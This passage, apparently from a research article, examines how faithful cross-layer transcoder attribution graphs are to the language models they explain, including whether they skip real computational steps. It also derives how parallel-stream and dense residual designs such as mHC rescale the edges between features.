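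The largest CLT for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token, and its normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%. A CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku with 30 million features, of which 235 were active on an average token, had an error of 21.7%. The 18-layer replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. Those prompts excluded tokens that the original model got wrong or predicted with more than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher.

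CLTs did better than per-layer transcoders with the same total number of features on agreement, reconstruction and interpretability. At equal training cost, they were better on some measures and equal on others. The graphs differed most in their replacement score, the share of influence on the output that traces back to input tokens rather than error nodes. On one example prompt, the score was 0.61 with the CLT and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders. Completeness, which gives partial credit for each explained step, hardly differed (0.80 against 0.78). On another prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

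To test the graphs' predictions, Ameisen and colleagues removed features in the original model and compared the effects on later features with the influence the graph assigns. The rank correlation over 20 prompts was 0.72. In a broader test, they applied the same perturbations to the original model and the local replacement model. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but they diverged considerably over further layers. Per-layer transcoders had broadly similar cosines, so the CLT's shorter paths didn't come with clearly more faithful responses.

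Freezing attention causes a more basic gap. Haiku correctly answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, in which 1945 was option B. The graph traced the answer to a feature for text that follows "(b)", but it did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct, because that step determined where attention went, and the graph treats attention as fixed.

### Open replications

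In 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compared transcoder variants on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) generally beat per-layer transcoders with roughly the same number of parameters, though not dramatically. On GPT-2, skip transcoders had lower reconstruction error, but their replacement scores were no better, possibly because the linear path carries errors forward. On Llama, skip transcoders had a net advantage, but a smaller one than CLTs had.

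Lower error at the output doesn't guarantee a better graph either. Fine-tuning a set of GPT-2 skip transcoders to match the original model's predictions reduced the KL divergence from 0.33 to 0.20 but also lowered the replacement score from 0.723 to 0.705. The group also found it useful to leave much of the sparsity to pruning, and recommends training with five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should contain.

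Training a CLT now takes little enough compute for academic groups to do it. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training would take 210 hours on one H100 processor for 2 million features on Gemma 2 2B, and 3,844 hours for 5 million on the nine-billion-parameter version. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released open software and used it to train a CLT on Llama-3.2-1B, with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers, in 17 hours on eight H100s. They report 70% to 80% explained variance, a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness of about 0.95 across that model and GPT-2. Ameisen and colleagues' examples used different models and prompts, so these scores don't show that the method has improved.

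Much of the saving comes from storage and from skipping inactive features. Compressing the stored activations reduced them from about 20 terabytes to 4 but introduced a 12.5% error in them. Few ready-made CLTs are available. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* announced open ones for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma in 2025, and Singhal and Kumar's *Believe it or Not* applied CLTs from Gemma Scope 2 to a fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B.

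Cross-layer decoders seem to have less of an advantage outside language. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026), transcoders with and without them preserved an image classifier's accuracy when they replaced only late layers, but reduced it when they replaced every layer at every token.

### Can a cross-layer transcoder skip a real step?

A decoder that writes to all later layers can merge repeated copies of a feature into one, but it can also skip an intermediate step that the model actually computes. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this skipping on a small network whose mechanism is known. The network computes "(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)" for inputs of +1 and −1. Its first layer computes whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d, and its second layer combines the results. A cross-layer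 transcoder (CLT) trained on all 16 inputs reconstructed both layers perfectly with no active features in the second. Four first-layer features, one for each input combination that makes the expression true, wrote the final answer directly.

The training penalty favors representing two steps as one whenever this reconstructs the outputs equally well. An active feature with one decoder vector of length 1 and $c f = 1$ has a penalty of $\tanh(1) \approx 0.76$. Adding a second decoder vector of length 1 makes the joined vector $\sqrt 2$ long and raises the penalty to 0.89, an increase of 0.13. Using a new feature in the later layer instead would add another 0.76.

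One proposed remedy is to sum the lengths of the decoder vectors, as the crosscoder penalty does, instead of taking the length of their concatenation. In the same example, this raises the penalty to $\tanh(2) \approx 0.96$, so the extra decoder still adds only 0.20. In an informal attempt with CLTs for Qwen 3, the change made little difference to how active features were distributed over layers, as one would expect from this arithmetic.

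In GPT-2 Small, the first layer of a CLT often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while jointly trained per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In graphs for Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the CLT's contribution to the output came from its first two layers, while the contribution from per-layer transcoders built up evenly across layers.

Neither pattern proves that the CLT is wrong, since early features may really do most of the computation. A case from Gemma 2 2B is stronger evidence against it. When the model recited the MIT software licence and reached the word "sell", per-layer transcoders found late features for lists of present-tense verbs. These features also responded to 11 of 20 newly written lists and to none of 20 control texts, and weakening them changed "sell" to "selling". The CLT graph had no matching features and made the prediction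 look like pure memorisation.

This is only one case, and per-layer transcoders have faults of their own. Lindsey and colleagues point out in their joint replication that transcoders can break up geometric structure. Other research suggests that transformers represent numbers on a helix and add them by a kind of trigonometry, whereas attribution graphs for addition consist of lookup features for particular combinations of digits. Ameisen and colleagues also acknowledge that merging amplification chains changes the causal structure. In their Copenhagen example, Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other over several layers, but the CLT's graph didn't show this interaction.

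The addition graph for Haiku shows that CLTs don't always remove intermediate steps. A CLT can skip a step only if its early features distinguish all the relevant cases, which takes four features in the XOR network but far more for two-digit sums. CLTs therefore probably skip steps mostly where there are few cases, as in memorised text. When a step appears in a CLT graph and passes an intervention test, there is reasonably good evidence that the model performs it, but a step's absence from the graph is weak evidence that the model doesn't.

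The clearest way to test a direct edge from an early feature to the output is to subtract the feature's write from the input of one sublayer in between, while leaving it on the skip path for the other sublayers. If the behaviour disappears, that sublayer performed a step that the graph left out. Limiting how many layers each feature can write to should also help. If each feature wrote only to its own layer and the next five, a 43-layer model would need 243 decoder blocks instead of 946.

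### How parallel streams rescale an edge

Nobody seems to have published a transcoder trained on a model with parallel streams. Peng and colleagues blamed slow progress partly on the lack of public pretrained mHC models. The release of DeepSeek-V4-Flash has since removed that obstacle. *mhc interp 1 previous token heads become attention sinks* lists circuit methods for mHC as future work. The rest of this section is therefore a derivation from the update equation and a proposal for using it.

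The transcoder itself needs no change, because a feed-forward sublayer in mHC still turns one vector of $d$ numbers into another. The transcoder should read the sublayer's input $u_l$ and predict its output $o_l$. If it read the stacked streams instead, its features could depend on content that the sublayer never receives.

The links between features do change. Number attention and feed-forward sublayers in one sequence. Sublayer $k$ adds $h_{\text{post},k}^\top o_k$ to the streams, the mixers of the sublayers in between act on it, as in the unrolled update of Xie and colleagues, and sublayer $m$ reads the result. With frozen routing, $o_k$ therefore arrives in the input of sublayer $m$ multiplied by

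$$g_{k\to m} = h_{\text{pre},m}\,H_{\text{res},m-1}\cdots H_{\text{res},k+1}\,h_{\text{post},k}^\top.$$

This single number is also the weight with which a steering vector added to the output of sublayer $k$ reaches sublayer $m$. For neighbouring sublayers there are no mixers in the product. The direct weight from feature $s$ to feature $t$ at the same token becomes

$$w_{s\to t} = \frac{1}{\nu_m}\sum_k g_{k\to m}\,\big(d_s^{\,k}\cdot e_t\big),$$

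where $k$ runs over the feed-forward sublayers to which $s$ writes before $m$, and $\nu_m$ is the frozen normalisation denominator of sublayer $m$. The learned scales of the normalisation are part of $e_t$. In an ordinary transformer every $g_{k\to m}$ is 1.

The same factor applies to the reconstruction error at sublayer $k$. Token embeddings start as equal copies in all streams, so in mHC they reach sublayer $m$ multiplied by the sum of that sublayer's read weights. For a route through an attention sublayer $j$, the usual attention terms are multiplied by $g_{k\to j}$, which uses the source token's routing weights, and by $g_{j\to m}$, which uses the destination token's.

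A graph can also end at a linear probe instead of an output token, as in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026). If the probe reads the stream mean, the factor for sublayer $k$ doesn't depend on the mixers and equals the sublayer's average write weight $\bar h_k$. This makes the stream mean a convenient first target for a graph in an mHC model.

### A two-stream example

For example, a two-stream model might have three consecutive sublayers, all treated as feed-forward. Sublayer 1 writes to the streams with weights 1.8 and 0.2, and sublayer 2 writes with weights 0.2 and 1.8. Sublayer 2's mixer has 0.9 on the diagonal and 0.1 elsewhere, so it changes the weights of the first write to 1.64 and 0.36.

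Feature $s$ in sublayer 1 has activation 2. The dot product of its decoder vector with $e_t$ is 0.6 for sublayer 1 and −0.3 for sublayer 2. Feature $t$ belongs to sublayer 3, which reads the streams with weights 0.9 and 0.1 on token A, and with 0.1 and 0.9 on token B. With $\nu_3 = 1$, the edges are:

| | $g_{1\to 3}$ | $g_{2\to 3}$ | Edge from $s$ to $t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 1 | 1 | $2\,(0.6 - 0.3) = 0.60$ |
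| Two streams, token A | 1.51 | 0.36 | $2\,(0.91 - 0.11) \approx 1.60$ |
| Two streams, token B | 0.49 | 1.64 | $2\,(0.29 - 0.49) \approx -0.40$ |

The same feature at the same strength promotes $t$ on token A and suppresses it on token B. In mHC no factor is negative, because Xie and colleagues kept the read and write weights non-negative to prevent signals from cancelling. Each decoder vector's contribution therefore keeps its sign, but the sum can still change sign because each vector has its own factor. An edge from a per-layer transcoder has only one decoder vector, so in mHC its size can change but its sign can't. In unconstrained hyper-connections, its sign can change too.

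Such a large switch between tokens should be uncommon in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, where most tokens in a sequence share the same top stream. But the factors also vary with the pair of sublayers, so ordinary dot products could still misrank a feature's incoming edges.

This also complicates connections that hold across prompts. In an ordinary transformer, the part of an edge that runs along the skip path is the source activation times a fixed weight that can be calculated without running the model. In mHC, that weight varies by token. One could average $g_{k\to m}$ over tokens where both features are active. Zhao and colleagues provide some support for averaging the mixers. When they fixed the early mixers at their averages in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, performance on six benchmarks fell by only 0.25 points and perplexity rose slightly. They didn't try the same with the read and write maps.

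The factors require little new code. Existing attribution software calculates edges with a backward pass that treats attention patterns and normalisation denominators as constants. If the pass also treats the three routing maps as constants, it includes every $g_{k\to m}$ automatically. The edges into each feature, plus any bias terms, should then add up to the feature's recorded activation before the threshold. If they don't, the software has missed a route or failed to hold something constant.

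### The factor with dense connections

With full Attention Residuals, sublayer $m$ receives $o_k$ with weight $a_{k,m}$, so this weight takes the place of $g_{k\to m}$. The other designs follow from their read equations in the same way:

| Residual pathway | Factor on the dot product | Varies by token |
|---|---|---|
| Identity hyper-connections | $h_{\text{pre},m}\cdot h_{\text{post},k}$ | Yes |
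| DenseFormer | $c_{k,m}$, counting all routes between the two layers | No |
| Full Attention Residuals | $a_{k,m}$ | Yes |
| Block Attention Residuals | The weight of the block that contains $k$ | Yes |
| Multi-Stream Attention Residuals | A separate factor for each coordinate | Yes |

DenseFormer is the only one of these designs that keeps connections fixed across prompts. Multi-Stream Attention Residuals requires multiplying the decoder vector by the factors, coordinate by coordinate, before taking the dot product. Its blending across tokens also creates edges that reach later tokens without passing through attention.

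Dense connections might make cross-layer decoders less useful. Attention Residuals keep every output at its original length, and a late sublayer can give an early sublayer's output a large weight, so the model gains less from writing the same feature repeatedly. If amplification chains are short in such models, per-layer transcoders would give nearly as compact a graph with far fewer weights and less risk of skipping a step. Counting duplicate features in a small model could test this guess.

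### What frozen routing hides

A feature can affect another by changing which streams a sublayer reads. Suppose feature $r$ writes a direction orthogonal to $e_t$, so its direct edge to $t$ is zero, but it changes sublayer 3's read weights from token A's to token B's. In the example above, the contribution of $s$ to $t$ then falls from 1.60 to −0.40. The graph would attribute the −0.40 to $s$ and none of the drop of 2 to $r$. Frozen attention hides the reason for Haiku's answer about the war in much the same way.

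Routing should be easier to add to the graph than attention, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash computes only 2,064 routing scores per token. With the normalisation frozen, each score is linear in the streams, so a feature's effect on it is the feature's activation times a sum of dot products, as with an ordinary edge. The graph could include the scores as nodes, leaving out those that no feature changes much. Later features depend nonlinearly on the scores, so edges leaving these nodes would be accurate only for small changes. Comparing ablations under frozen and live routing would show which features need the extra nodes.

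A small mHC model with per-layer transcoders would be enough to test the whole proposal. The test would use the edges to predict the effects of removing features, once with the factors $g_{k\to m}$ and once with all of them set to 1, and compare both sets of predictions with real ablations under live routing. The comparison should use features at least two steps away because direct edges would prove little, as in ordinary models. If the factors don't raise the rank correlation for these distant features, changes in routing or reconstruction errors matter more than the correction.
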